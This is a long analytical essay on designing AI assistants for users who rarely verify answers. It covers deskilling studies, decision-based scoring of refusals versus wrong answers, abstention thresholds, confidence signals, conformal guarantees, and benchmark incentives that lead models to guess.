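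Assistance designed for people who don't check may also leave them less able to cope without it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people for a month at the MIT Media Lab for *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*. In three sessions two weeks apart, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that searched the web and argued for the correct verdict. Finally, they judged new items alone.

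Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. But when people then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline came from failing to spot fakes. Over the month, people also agreed with the chatbot more often, and their messages showed no more independent reasoning. On this evidence, a tool that checks facts for people can make them more accurate while they use it but worse at judging items without it.

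The researchers propose an assistant that makes people think. Participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to do better alone afterwards. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, from MIT News, quotes Danry on a trade-off "between speed and effort". If that is right, users save time now when a design gives them a finished verdict, but they lose a skill.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. It had no comparison group that judged news for a month without AI, so boredom or harder items could account for some of the fall. Rani and colleagues also tested people at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot. If people had lost the skill, those scores should have fallen too. They were 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, but this could be chance (95% confidence interval −15.3 to +1.7). Scores clearly declined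 only on items people judged straight after talking to the chatbot, when they may have been tired or still waiting for its help. The finding about guiding questions comes from an exploratory comparison of many conversational strategies and could also be chance.

The researchers tested whether people could spot a fake by looking at it, without searching for the story or asking anyone, so they did not measure checking either. Someone could get worse at spotting fakes this way and still look things up as often as before. Losing a skill is a real risk where people must sometimes work without the assistant, as doctors do when a system fails, and designers of assistants for such users should test their unaided performance separately. For a user who will have the assistant whenever the question comes up, a gain of 21 points may be worth more than the lost skill.

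The argument that incentives and training can get people to check more is harder to answer because it is largely correct. But the experiments relied on payments and instant marking that no ordinary product can offer, and people still followed most of the wrong answers they asked for. Although schools and employers may do better over time, a company releasing an assistant this year has to serve its current users, including those who never receive the training.

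### When to treat the rate as fixed

A designer can use a short calculation to decide whether to expect more checking for a particular product and type of question. If, under the rule, checking isn't worth the time, money and access it actually requires of these users, the designer should treat the rate of checking as fixed. Reminders won't change it for long, and users would be right to ignore them. The only way to change the result is to reduce what checking requires or make it more likely to expose an error.

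If checking does pay, the designer should work out how much of it the product would need. Let *a* be the largest share of answers that can lead to a wrong action before the harm becomes unacceptable. Since the share of answers that lead to a wrong action is *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*), the checking rate must be at least

*c* = (1 − *a*/*e*) / *d*.

Suppose that 5% of answers are wrong and a check exposes 80% of errors. If the designer can accept wrong actions on 4% of answers, a quarter of users must check. A good button next to the answer might get that many to check. If the designer can accept only 1%, every user must check every time, and no experiment described here came close to that rate.

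When the required checking rate looks achievable, the designer can try to reach it and measure the result with planted errors. The designer should measure during ordinary use and again some months later, because almost all of the encouraging results come from single sessions with people who knew they were in a study. The design should assume the old rate until the higher one has lasted.

For the question about ibuprofen and a blood thinner, suppose a one-click check raised the checking rate from 10% to 45%. If the error rate and the quality of the checks stayed the same, the share of answers that lead to a wrong action would fall from 4.6% to 3.2%. The button would be worth adding, but a designer who can accept at most 1% would still have to change what the assistant tells the 55% of users who still don't check.

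## Scoring a design by the decisions it produces

Once a designer accepts that most users won't check, the way to compare two versions of an assistant is to count what those users end up doing. The simplest score assumes that people follow every answer they get:

share right = coverage × accuracy when answering + (1 − coverage) × accuracy of the fallback.

The accuracy of the fallback is the share of questions the system declines on which the user still does the right thing. If the system answers everything, coverage is 100% and the score equals the system's accuracy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that most rankings of AI models reward accuracy alone, although a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

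### A thousand questions

Take a hypothetical system that gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. Its developer makes it decline the 150 answers it is least certain of, half of which would have been right. That leaves 850 answers, 825 right and 25 wrong, so accuracy when answering rises from 90% to 97%. Left alone with the other 150 questions, users get 45 right, get 45 wrong and do nothing about 60. The share right is

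0.85 × 0.97 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.87.

Declining lowers this score because users do the right thing 870 times instead of 900. The score doesn't reflect the drop in wrong actions from 100 to 70, because it treats a wrong action as no worse than inaction. Counting a right action as 1, a wrong one as −*k* and inaction as 0 corrects this. Answering everything then scores 900 − 100*k*, and declining scores 870 − 70*k*. Declining scores higher whenever *k* is greater than 1, meaning a wrong action does more harm than a right one does good.

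What happens to a question after the system declines it matters as much as the refusal itself. The last two rows of the table show two hypothetical outcomes for the 150 declined questions. In the first, the system sends them to a pharmacist, who settles 135 correctly and 5 wrongly. In the second, users take them to a weaker chatbot, which gets 60 right and 90 wrong.

| Design | Right | Wrong | No action | Score if *k* = 1 | Score if *k* = 5 |
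|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 900 | 100 | 0 | 800 | 400 |
| Decline 150, users left alone | 870 | 70 | 60 | 800 | 520 |
| Decline 150, pharmacist answers | 960 | 30 | 10 | 930 | 810 |
| Decline 150, users ask a weaker chatbot | 885 | 115 | 0 | 770 | 310 |

At any *k*, declining is better with the pharmacist and worse with the weaker chatbot, even though the assistant's accuracy on the questions it answers is the same in both cases.

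Few designers could estimate *k* exactly, but they only need to know whether it is above or below the break-even point, which is the number of right actions lost divided by the number of wrong actions avoided (here 30/30). If the break-even point for a question about medicines were 0.2, designers could see that declining was worthwhile without a precise estimate of harm. Like the checking rate, *k* needs a separate value for each level of stakes, or thousands of harmless questions about films would outweigh a few about drug doses.

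Inaction scores 0 because the designer measures the other two outcomes against it, though inaction may still be harmful. So *k* is the harm of acting wrongly divided by the benefit of acting rightly, each compared with doing nothing. For a healthy adult with a headache, the right dose brings a little relief and a dangerous one could damage the liver, so *k* is large. For the person with epilepsy who has missed a tablet, taking it when they should has a large benefit, which lowers *k* and weakens the case for declining.

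The choice of score can change which model ranks first, as results from two of OpenAI's older models show. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 hard factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks first. If people did nothing whenever a model declined, gpt-5-thinking-mini would rank first at any *k* above about 0.04, because it gives two fewer right answers per hundred questions but 49 fewer wrong ones. If people instead acted on every declined question, gpt-5-thinking-mini would still rank first as long as they were right on more than about 4% of them. SimpleQA favors cautious models, though, because on easier questions far more of the answers a model withholds would have been right.

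### Reweighting laboratory results

The same problem affects experiments on how people use AI. Researchers who want to study errors need plenty of them, so they use an AI that is wrong much more often than a real product. Shaw and Nave made the chatbot wrong about half the time in their puzzle experiments. In the user studies for *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the AI was wrong on 29% of problems in one version and 36% in another. If a measure helps people resist wrong answers but also makes them doubt right ones, an experiment with so many errors gives too much weight to the benefit.

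Suppose a warning raises the share of right decisions by 15 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 points when the AI is right. With *e* as the share of answers that are wrong, its overall effect in points is

15*e* − 5(1 − *e*) = 20*e* − 5.

The warning gains 5 points if half of the answers are wrong, breaks even at 25%, and loses 4 points at 5%. A team could run a sound experiment with an AI that is wrong half the time, find a clear improvement, and release a feature that makes users' decisions worse because the AI they use is wrong less than 25% of the time.

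Reweighting can also make a result look better. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to the chatbot raised the share of puzzles solved by about 25 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 14 when the chatbot was wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the net gain was about 5 points. If the chatbot had been wrong only 9% of the time and people had responded to it in the same way, the net gain would have been nearly 22 points.

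Participants might well have responded differently if errors had been rarer, since frequent errors can put people on their guard. A warning might therefore have a smaller effect, helpful or harmful, in ordinary use than it did in the laboratory. Reweighting corrects the mix of right and wrong answers, but only an experiment with a realistic error rate could account for this difference in behavior.

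### How often a popular assistant is wrong

The ideal figure for *e* would be the share of false answers among those that ordinary users of a popular assistant act on. OpenAI published a figure close to this when it launched GPT-5 in 2025. According to its *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 11.6% of responses from the standard model, and 4.8% from the version that reasons before replying, contained at least one major incorrect claim. OpenAI's newer figures are less useful here because they come from prompts chosen because models tend to get them wrong. On those prompts, according to *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the larger of two new models makes roughly 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor. OpenAI warns that the results do not show how often errors occur in production.

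The best evidence for 2026 on a product with a mass audience is a test of Google's AI Overviews. Oumi, an AI start-up, ran it for the New York Times using the SimpleQA benchmark. *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), The Star's reprint of the Times report, says the overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a stronger model. At that 9% error rate, the hypothetical warning would lower the share of right decisions by 3.2 percentage points.

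That 9% is probably too high for everyday use. Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and that its questions are unlike real searches. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, replied that Google's models score within about 3% of their SimpleQA results on the corrected version that Google prefers. This answers the complaint about mistakes but not the one about real searches, since the corrected version draws on the same hard questions. Webb also reports that the February result rests on 1,609 questions, fewer than the 4,326 in the newspaper's report, because Oumi could assess only summaries whose cited passages it could find. Google's objection weakens the case for adding the warning, because the warning does more harm when there are fewer errors in real use.

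A study of ordinary searches supports the same conclusion. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026 and split the resulting summaries into 98,020 separate claims. Of these, 4.1% conflicted with the pages cited for them, and another 7.0% had no counterpart in the text the researchers could retrieve. If 4.1% is the error rate, the warning loses 4.2 points. If the claims in both groups were all false, about 11% of the total, it would still lose 2.8. But the study measured whether the cited pages supported the claims, so the true error rate could differ, because a claim copied from a mistaken page counts as supported and a claim missing from the page may be correct.

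They also counted individual claims, but a user may need the whole answer to be right. If a summary made ten claims and each had an independent 4.1% chance of conflicting with its source, about a third of such summaries would contain at least one conflict. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share would be lower, but it could still be several times the rate per claim. The designer therefore has to count errors in whatever the user acts on, which may be a single claim, such as the year a museum opened, or a whole set of instructions for fitting a gas heater.

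Error rates also vary with the subject and the way people ask. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories. GPT-5 got 85.0% right and Gemini 3 Flash 95.6%. When the chatbots had to answer in their own words, accuracy fell by 16–17% on average, and a drop that large would make GPT-5 inaccurate enough for the warning to help. When a question contained a subtle false premise, such as a detail the user had misremembered, chatbots that had been 88–96% accurate were only 19–70% accurate.

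Health questions come close to the break-even point. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, collected AI Overviews for more than 3,400 health questions in September 2026 and used an AI grader to score them against criteria written by physicians. For some questions, the physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim that a poor answer might make, and 22.2% of the AI Overviews for those questions contained it. This rate covers only questions on which physicians could foresee a particular mistake, so it isn't the error rate for health searches in general.

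| Setting | Answers wrong | Effect of the warning, in points |
|---|---|---|
| News questions with a false premise | 30% to 81% | +1.0 to +11.2 |
| Puzzles with planted errors | 50% | +5.0 |
| Laboratory task, less accurate AI | 36% | +2.2 |
| Laboratory tasks, more accurate AI | 29% | +0.8 |
| Health summaries where doctors foresaw a harmful claim | 22.2% | −0.6 |
| GPT-5 on same-day news, multiple choice | 15% | −2.0 |
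| AI Overviews on hard factual questions | 9% | −3.2 |
| AI Overviews on trending searches, by claim | 4.1% | −4.2 |

A measure that harms decisions on average may still be worth using on some questions. In the 1,000-question example, the system is wrong 10% of the time overall, so showing the warning with every answer would lead to 30 fewer right decisions. Showing it only with the 150 least certain answers, half of which are wrong, would lead to about seven more. This works only if the system can identify which of its answers are doubtful.

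Whether the warning helps can also depend on how harmful wrong actions are. So far, the warning has moved people between right and wrong actions, so *k* has made no difference. Suppose instead that people who heed it do nothing. With an error rate of 9%, the warning would then prevent 1.35 wrong actions (15% of nine) and 4.55 right ones (5% of 91) in every 100 answers. It would be worth having if *k* were above about 3.4, which is plausible for a question about medicines but much less so for one about shop opening hours.

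A reliable error rate isn't enough to decide whether the system should have answered at all, because the formula also includes the accuracy of the fallback. Oumi's test measured how accurate the answers were. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that Oumi didn't test whether people would have learned more from the ordinary search results.

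### Why substitute measures mislead

Decisions are hard to observe, so teams often measure something easier, commonly trust, and assume that decisions will improve with it. In a search experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. So greater trust can help or harm, depending on the error rate and the stakes. Suppose a warmer tone leads people to act on 100 answers they would otherwise have ignored, and 91 of those answers are right. Trust has gone up, but decisions have got worse overall if a wrong action does more than about ten times as much harm as a right one does good.

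Satisfaction has a weaker link to accuracy, because a user who doesn't check may never find out that an answer was wrong. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 cases, found 12 replies that made factual claims, and identified two instances in which the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user dismissed correct replies about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. The sample is far too small to show how often this happens. But a designer could easily raise satisfaction while lowering the score by replacing refusals with guesses. In the 1,000-question example, 150 more people would get the answer they came for, and would probably be happier, while the score at *k* = 5 would fall from 520 to 400.

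People's confidence in their decisions is no more reliable a measure. In one of three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), showing people the AI's prediction made them more accurate, and adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. On questions from a law school admission test, though, people shown explanations agreed most often with correct predictions and recovered most often from wrong ones. A team that measured only confidence could not have distinguished these two results.

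Citation quality can even fall as accuracy rises. Between Oumi's two tests, AI Overviews became more accurate, but the share of correct answers that their linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. The February version was therefore better for someone who never opens a source, even though its citations were worse. Agnoli and colleagues also found no relationship between a health summary's accuracy and whether its cited pages supported it.

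Calibration, too, can improve while decisions get worse. Suppose the system in the 1,000-question example states 99% confidence in 850 of its answers, of which 97% are right, and 70% confidence in the other 150, of which half are right. It is overconfident about both groups. It declines any question on which its confidence is below 80%, so it declines the less reliable 150. Now the developer retunes it to state 90% confidence in every answer. Since 900 of the 1,000 answers are right, calibration across the whole set is perfect. But the system no longer declines any questions, and users take 100 wrong actions instead of 70. Retuning would seldom make a real system's confidence so uniform. The problem arises because calibration measures whether stated confidence matches average accuracy, while a design that declines or warns also needs stated confidence to separate good answers from bad.

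A design that reduces overreliance can still make decisions worse overall. *Adjust for Trust* defines overreliance as the share of wrong AI answers that people switch to after first deciding differently, and underreliance as the share of right answers that they fail to switch to. These shares have different denominators, so a designer can't compare changes in them directly. If the AI is wrong in 9% of the cases where it disagrees with the person's first decision, a 10-point drop in overreliance improves 0.9 decisions per 100 such cases, while a 2-point rise in underreliance spoils 1.8. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists 13 studies that measured overreliance and eight that measured underreliance. Some of the others also recorded accuracy, but at the error rate of their own experiment.

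A crude measure can reduce overreliance and still increase wrong actions. Suppose a frightening banner makes people discard one answer in five, regardless of quality. In the 1,000-question example, they now follow 80 of the 100 wrong answers, so overreliance falls by a fifth. But they also discard 180 right answers, which leaves them to handle 200 questions alone. If they do as well on those as they did on the 150 declined questions, they get 60 right, get 60 wrong and drop 80. That makes 780 right actions and 140 wrong ones, compared with 900 and 100 before the banner. People would probably do better than that, since many of the 200 questions are easier than the declined ones, but even if they got only 40 wrong, wrong actions would rise to 120.

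People can follow an AI about as often as it is right and still lose accuracy by following it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two sources of loss: following the AI too often or too rarely, and failing to tell when it is right from when it is wrong. It measures both against the payoff that a fully rational person would expect from the same task. If a system is right 90% of the time and someone rejects 10% of its answers at random, then out of 100 answers they will, on average, follow 81 right ones and nine wrong ones, and reject nine right ones and one wrong one. If they get three of the ten rejected questions right on their own, they make 84 right decisions, compared with 90 if they had followed every answer.

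## Setting the point at which the system declines

A system should decline a question when the user will do better without its answer. The scoring used so far, with 1 for a right action, −*k* for a wrong one and 0 for inaction, shows where that point lies. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right. Let *v* be the value of the fallback, meaning the average score of whatever the user does if the system declines. A user who follows the answer scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average. The system should answer when this is more than *v*, which is when

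*p* > (*k* + *v*) / (1 + *k*).

### How the fallback moves the bar

Suppose a wrong action does three times as much harm as a right one does good, so *k* is 3. The minimum chance of being right that justifies giving an answer then depends heavily on the fallback.

| What the user does if the system declines | *v* | Answer if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a weaker chatbot, which is right 40% of the time and wrong 60% | −1.4 | 40% |
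| Guesses, and is right 30% of the time, wrong 30%, and otherwise does nothing | −0.6 | 60% |
| Does nothing | 0 | 75% |
| Asks an expert, who is right 95% of the time and costs nothing | 0.8 | 95% |

For the chatbot and the expert, the bar equals the fallback's own accuracy. This is true for any *k* if the fallback always leads to an action, because the user is then choosing between two advisers and should get the one that is right more often. If seeing the expert is a burden equal to a fifth of the benefit of a right action, *v* drops to 0.6 and the bar drops to 90%.

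The designer needs to know the value of the fallback on questions near the bar. This is probably lower than its value on all questions, because a question that is hard for the assistant may be hard for a pharmacist too. When users have different fallbacks and the system can't tell the users apart, the best single bar uses their average *v*. If half would guess and half would reach the expert, the average is 0.1 and the bar is 77.5%.

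The rule assumes that nobody checks the answers. If checks caught half of the wrong answers, and users who found an error did nothing, a wrong answer would do half as much harm on average, and the bar for users who do nothing after a refusal would fall from 75% to 60%. A designer who counts on checks that never happen will set the bar too low. Users who ignore an answer don't affect the bar, provided they do what they would have done after a refusal.

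The idea of letting a system decline is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for pattern recognition, which is to reject a case when the probability of the most likely category falls below a set level. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, used the term "risk–coverage trade-off" for the balance between risk, the share of wrong answers among those the system gives, and coverage, the share of cases it answers.

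The hypothetical system that gets 900 of 1,000 questions right illustrates this trade-off. Suppose the questions fall into four groups, and the system answers the groups in order, starting with the one where its answers are most reliable.

| Questions in group | Share right | Coverage so far | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 99% | 70% | 1.0% |
| 150 | 88% | 85% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 65% | 95% | 6.3% |
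| 50 | 20% | 100% | 10.0% |

With a bar of 95% the system answers only the first group, with 75% the first two, and with 60% the first three.

A company that can't agree on *k* may prefer to set a risk target instead. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes this approach, in which the system answers as many questions as it can while keeping its risk under the target. With a target of 5%, the system in the table could answer the first two groups and about 58 questions from the third. Each of those 58 answers has only a 65% chance of being right, which is too low if *k* is 3 and users would otherwise do nothing. The target still allows them because the more reliable answers keep the average risk low enough. A risk target is easier to explain to a board than *k*, but it can allow answers that harm the people who receive them.

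### Where a confidence signal comes from

Designers can't directly observe the probability *p* that a given answer is right, so they estimate it from a signal, such as the system's confidence score. They run the system on questions with known answers, group its answers by score, and count how many in each group are right. If 70% of the answers with a score near 0.9 are right, they treat a score of 0.9 as a 70% chance of being right. This process, called recalibration, corrects scores that are too high or too low, but it can't help if right answers score no higher than wrong ones.

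The easiest confidence signal to obtain comes from probabilities the model already computes. A language model writes in tokens, which are small pieces of text, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of that exact wording. But a correct answer can have many wordings, which share the probability between them, and long answers get low scores because more probabilities are multiplied together.

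One way to decide when to decline is to show the model its answer in a new conversation, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability the model assigns to "yes". *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared this signal with the refusals of small open models. When both methods declined the same number of questions, the models' own refusals discarded about seven more correct answers per hundred refusals than the signal did. The signal's advantage varied between models and depended on how the study treated answers that changed from one prompt to another.

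Training can distort these probabilities. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes the distortion to adjustments that sharpen the probabilities and to training on human feedback that rewards confident replies whether or not they are right. In Moon's multiple-choice tests, overconfidence was 9.3 percentage points higher after models were trained on preferred replies than at the previous stage of training.

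A designer who can't see the token probabilities can still ask the model to state its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) showed models a question and their earlier answer, and had them choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a range of ten percentage points. A threshold of 75% falls in the middle of one of those ranges, so the scale can't separate answers just above it from answers just below. More seriously, the stated confidence may have little to do with accuracy, as with the dosing questions.

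Better training may help. A common method rewards a model for a right answer and gives it nothing for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that this often damages calibration, and adds a second reward based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A wrong answer loses 0.81 if the model stated 90% confidence, but only 0.36 if it stated 60%. Adding this reward improved both calibration and accuracy.

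Repeating the question is slower but can expose an invented answer. OpenAI researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July (or 7 March, if the month came first), 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats such incompatible answers as a sign that the model has no stable information behind them. A system could decline whenever fewer than, say, eight of ten attempts agree.

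Relying on agreement between repeated answers fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered either two or three in ten trials, though the correct answer is one. If nine of those answers had been the same number, a system that relied on agreement would have accepted it. Misconceptions that are common in the training data cause the same problem, and they are the errors a user is least likely to catch.

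A system that searches the web can check whether the pages it found support its answer, and decline if they don't. The check catches invented claims but not claims copied from a mistaken page. It also rejects correct answers that the linked pages don't fully support, which were common in Oumi's test of AI Overviews. OpenAI's researchers say that search doesn't help with miscalculations, and that a model still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful.

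Finally, the system can have a tool or a second model check the answer. A calculator can confirm a sum, and a program can compare a dose with the label, though the rule-based checker could process few of the dosing questions. A second model can handle almost any question but may share the first one's errors, particularly if it comes from the same family. Moon's two model graders agreed on whether an answer was correct in 98.2% of the cases both treated as attempts, but they were marking against a reference answer. A live assistant doesn't have one, so such results can overstate how well a second model would check its answers.

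### Thresholds with a guarantee

Once the designer has a signal, they have to choose the lowest score at which the system will answer. Conformal methods set this threshold using held-out questions, which have known answers and played no part in building the system, and provide a guarantee about errors.

Suppose the designer wants at most 3% of questions to receive a wrong answer. The system answers *n* held-out questions and records a score for each answer. The designer then looks for the lowest threshold at which

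(*w* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ 0.03,

where *w* is the number of held-out questions that would still get a wrong answer. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next question goes wrong. With 999 held-out questions, *w* can be at most 29. The chance that a new question gets a wrong answer is then no more than 3%.

This works with any signal, but with a poor one the system has to decline more questions. If the system is wrong 10% of the time and its score is random, it has to decline about 70% of questions to meet the limit. The 3% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines, so if it answers only 30% of them, as many as one in ten of its answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. Users who get an answer will care more about the error rate among answers.

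Designers can apply the same idea to a longer answer by removing individual claims. They split each held-out answer into claims, score every claim and mark which ones are false. They then note the highest score given to a false claim in each answer, since a threshold at that level would remove all of that answer's false claims. With 99 held-out answers, they sort these scores from low to high and take the 90th as the threshold. The system then keeps only claims that score above it. At least 90% of new answers will contain no false claim after filtering.

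An empty answer counts as free of false claims, so a filter can meet its guarantee by deleting nearly everything. It can also delete a warning the user needs. Suppose an answer states that ibuprofen relieves headaches, gives the usual adult dose, and warns people on blood thinners to ask a pharmacist first. If the warning gets a low score, the filter removes it and keeps the other two claims. Someone on a blood thinner may then follow the answer and come to harm, even though the filter has met its guarantee, which covers only the truth of the claims that remain. A designer could reduce this risk by tying each warning to the advice it qualifies, so that the filter must keep or remove both.

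Both guarantees assume that the held-out questions and the new ones are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix and that their order carries no information. The labels must also be right, and the designer can't keep adjusting the system on the same held-out questions. Even then, each guarantee holds only on average over questions and possible held-out sets, so the 3% may not hold for questions about medicines, for one user, or for one language.

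### Why models guess, and whether a stated penalty stops them

A threshold would matter less if models already declined to answer when they were likely to be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that they often guess instead because the usual tests reward guessing.

The argument starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has seen too little about them can't distinguish a true statement from a plausible false one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could still teach the model to avoid these errors by answering "I don't know".

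Most tests of AI models give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than declining. Nine of ten popular benchmarks that researchers examined scored answers as simply right or wrong. Developers who tune their models to do well on these tests will get models that guess.

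They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns more than zero on average only when *p* exceeds *t*. The penalty is 1 point at 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90% (the paper gives 2 at 75%, but its formula gives 3). This is the earlier rule for a user who does nothing after a refusal, with *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*). Some school examinations have long worked this way, including India's engineering entrance tests and earlier versions of the SAT.

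The researchers concede that a penalty should ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical for a benchmark because harm depends on the application and the users. A designer with one product and known users can come closer to that ideal. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out a second difficulty: a penalty gives a model an incentive to decline but doesn't ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

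Tests of stated penalties have been discouraging. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested four leading models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). According to Moon, the models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% all four scored worse than a system that declined everything. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) put the penalty in the instructions, and Moon describes the resulting refusal rates as nearly flat. Scores improved when the researchers ignored the models' decisions about whether to answer and afterwards applied a threshold to the models' stated confidence.

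Moon's own experiment helps explain why. It tested 12 versions of four small open models on 1,000 short factual questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, all 12 scored worse than they would have by declining every question. On 500 of the questions, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", and the average refusal rate rose from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the refusal rate by 0.8 points, so the models were responding to the option to abstain and not to the penalty for an error. The higher refusal rate alone is therefore not evidence that the models had become careful.

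The models might have ignored the threshold because they couldn't estimate how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon gave the models the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to answer. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, so even when given this probability, they didn't compare it with the threshold. These models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a current flagship model, and the leading models in the *Nature* study did at least change their behavior in the right direction.

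Training a model to follow a threshold is hard. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aimed for a single model that would adapt to any level of risk. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that an earlier method of this kind failed to learn different behavior for different thresholds, and proposes a new method. Moon's result in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which tested penalties of up to 100 points, is more useful for designers. A single model that was told the penalty responded only weakly to it, but separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better than an outside threshold when penalties were high.

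For most teams, it is safer to keep the threshold out of the prompt. The model produces an answer, and separate code shows it to the user only if the recalibrated signal meets the threshold. If the signal is held fixed, raising the threshold can then never increase the number of answers shown, which a prompt instruction can't guarantee.

### How often current models guess

Leading models differ widely in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with 3,000 private factual questions, which each model answers once and without tools, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that aren't fully correct, including partial answers and refusals, so it measures how often a model guesses wrong on the questions it doesn't get right.

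Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that lets it reason longest. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

A low guessing rate doesn't by itself make a model the best choice. The company also publishes a net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which corresponds to a *k* of 1. From that score and the guessing rate, we can estimate how often Claude Opus 5.5 was right and wrong, and then score three of the models at other values of *k*. These scores assume that users do nothing after a refusal and that partial answers count as zero.

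| Model and effort | Guessing rate | Right | Wrong | Score if *k* = 1 | Score if *k* = 3 | Score if *k* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | 65% | 17% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | 58% | 5% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | 48% | 2% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

If wrong answers did no harm, Claude Opus 5.5 would rank first because it gets the most questions right. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first when *k* is between about 0.6 and 4, and Gemini 4 Argon ranks first above that. The scores come from rounded figures, so Gemini 4 Carbon's two-point lead at *k* = 3 means little.

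These questions are hard and the models had no access to search, so the error rates don't describe everyday use. Designers also can't compare them with figures from before October 2026, when the company removed the easiest questions. The rates were measured without an outside confidence threshold below which the system declines. If a team had a good enough signal for detecting wrong guesses, it could add such a threshold to Claude Opus 5.5 and block many of them. The system might then keep more right answers than a model that declines readily, but the published rates don't show whether it would.

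The incentives may be starting to change. Artificial Analysis now gives 5% of the weight in its main index to the guessing rate and 10% to accuracy on the same questions. Its Decision Index also includes multiple-choice questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, with an option to decline. Developers who compete in these rankings have some reason to let their models decline.

### What upsets a threshold

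Overconfidence makes the system answer when it should decline. Suppose the threshold is 75%, and the system is right on only 60% of the answers to which it assigns 80%. If *k* is 3, each of these answers scores −0.6 on average, while declining would have scored 0. Recalibration solves the problem if the estimates are all too high but still in the right order. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer the best one when the probabilities contain errors, and some error is unavoidable.

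A threshold also goes out of date when the questions change. Moon recalibrated a signal on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, which covered both popular and obscure subjects. At a threshold of 75%, the signal did worse than simply giving the models the option to abstain, even though the threshold had no effect on when those models abstained. A product's questions can change in a similar way when a news story prompts people to ask about a new drug. If 3% of its usual answers are wrong but 20% of its answers about the drug are, and the drug accounts for a tenth of all answers, the overall error rate rises to 4.7%. An update to the model can shift the signal even if the questions stay the same.

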